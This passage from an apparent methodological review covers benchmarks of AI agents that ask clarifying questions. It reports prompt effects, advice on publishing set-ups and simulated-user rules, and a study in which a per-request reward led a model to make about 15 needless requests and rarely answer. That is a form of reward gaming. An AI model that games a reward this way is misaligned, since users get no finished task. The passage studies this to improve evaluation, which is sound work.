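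Hints had a similar effect to Ambig-SWE's strong prompt. When the prompt suggested a useful action, such as rotating the object, models made an average of 1.9 more requests per item. Accuracy rose from 17.5% to 25.8%, no better than random choice, and in 16% of cases the models kept requesting help until they ran out of steps. Showing the models their own earlier turns also raised the average number of requests from 0.5 to 1.8, but it lowered accuracy by seven points because the models tended to repeat earlier actions.

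The reward used in training can also lead a model to over-ask. De Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a smaller or equal reward for a valid request. With a reward of 0.5 per request, the model averaged 0.9 requests and its accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4%. With a reward of 1 per request, it averaged 15.1 requests and rarely reached a correct answer. LLaVA-NeXT Mistral reached 40.7% accuracy with a reward of 1 per request, so the risk also depends on the model.

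### What to publish about the set-up

Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to ask about 81% of the incomplete issues in Ambig-SWE under one prompt and 9% under another. Neither figure means much without the prompt's wording, so a benchmark should publish the full instructions it gives the tested system, including any mention of a user, any warning about ambiguity, and the number of turns allowed.

A benchmark should name the model that plays the simulated user and publish the rules it follows, including what the user knows, how much it reveals at once, and how it responds to vague questions, needless questions and wrong guesses. The model may not follow these rules, so the benchmark's makers should also check a sample of its replies for volunteered and invented facts.

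The most useful single check is to run a baseline that asks "Could you tell me more?" on every request with the benchmark's simulated user. If it finishes many more tasks than a baseline that never asks, the simulated user is rewarding questions that show no understanding of the request. Testing systems with at least two prompts, one of which doesn't mention ambiguity, would show whether their ranking depends on the wording.

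Zhou and colleagues recommend that studies making claims about real users repeat a smaller set of tasks with people, covering every domain and both easy and hard tasks, and report whether the ranking of agents stays the same. They warn that agreement among several simulated users can't replace testing with people, since most of the simulated customers they tested made the agent look better than real people did.
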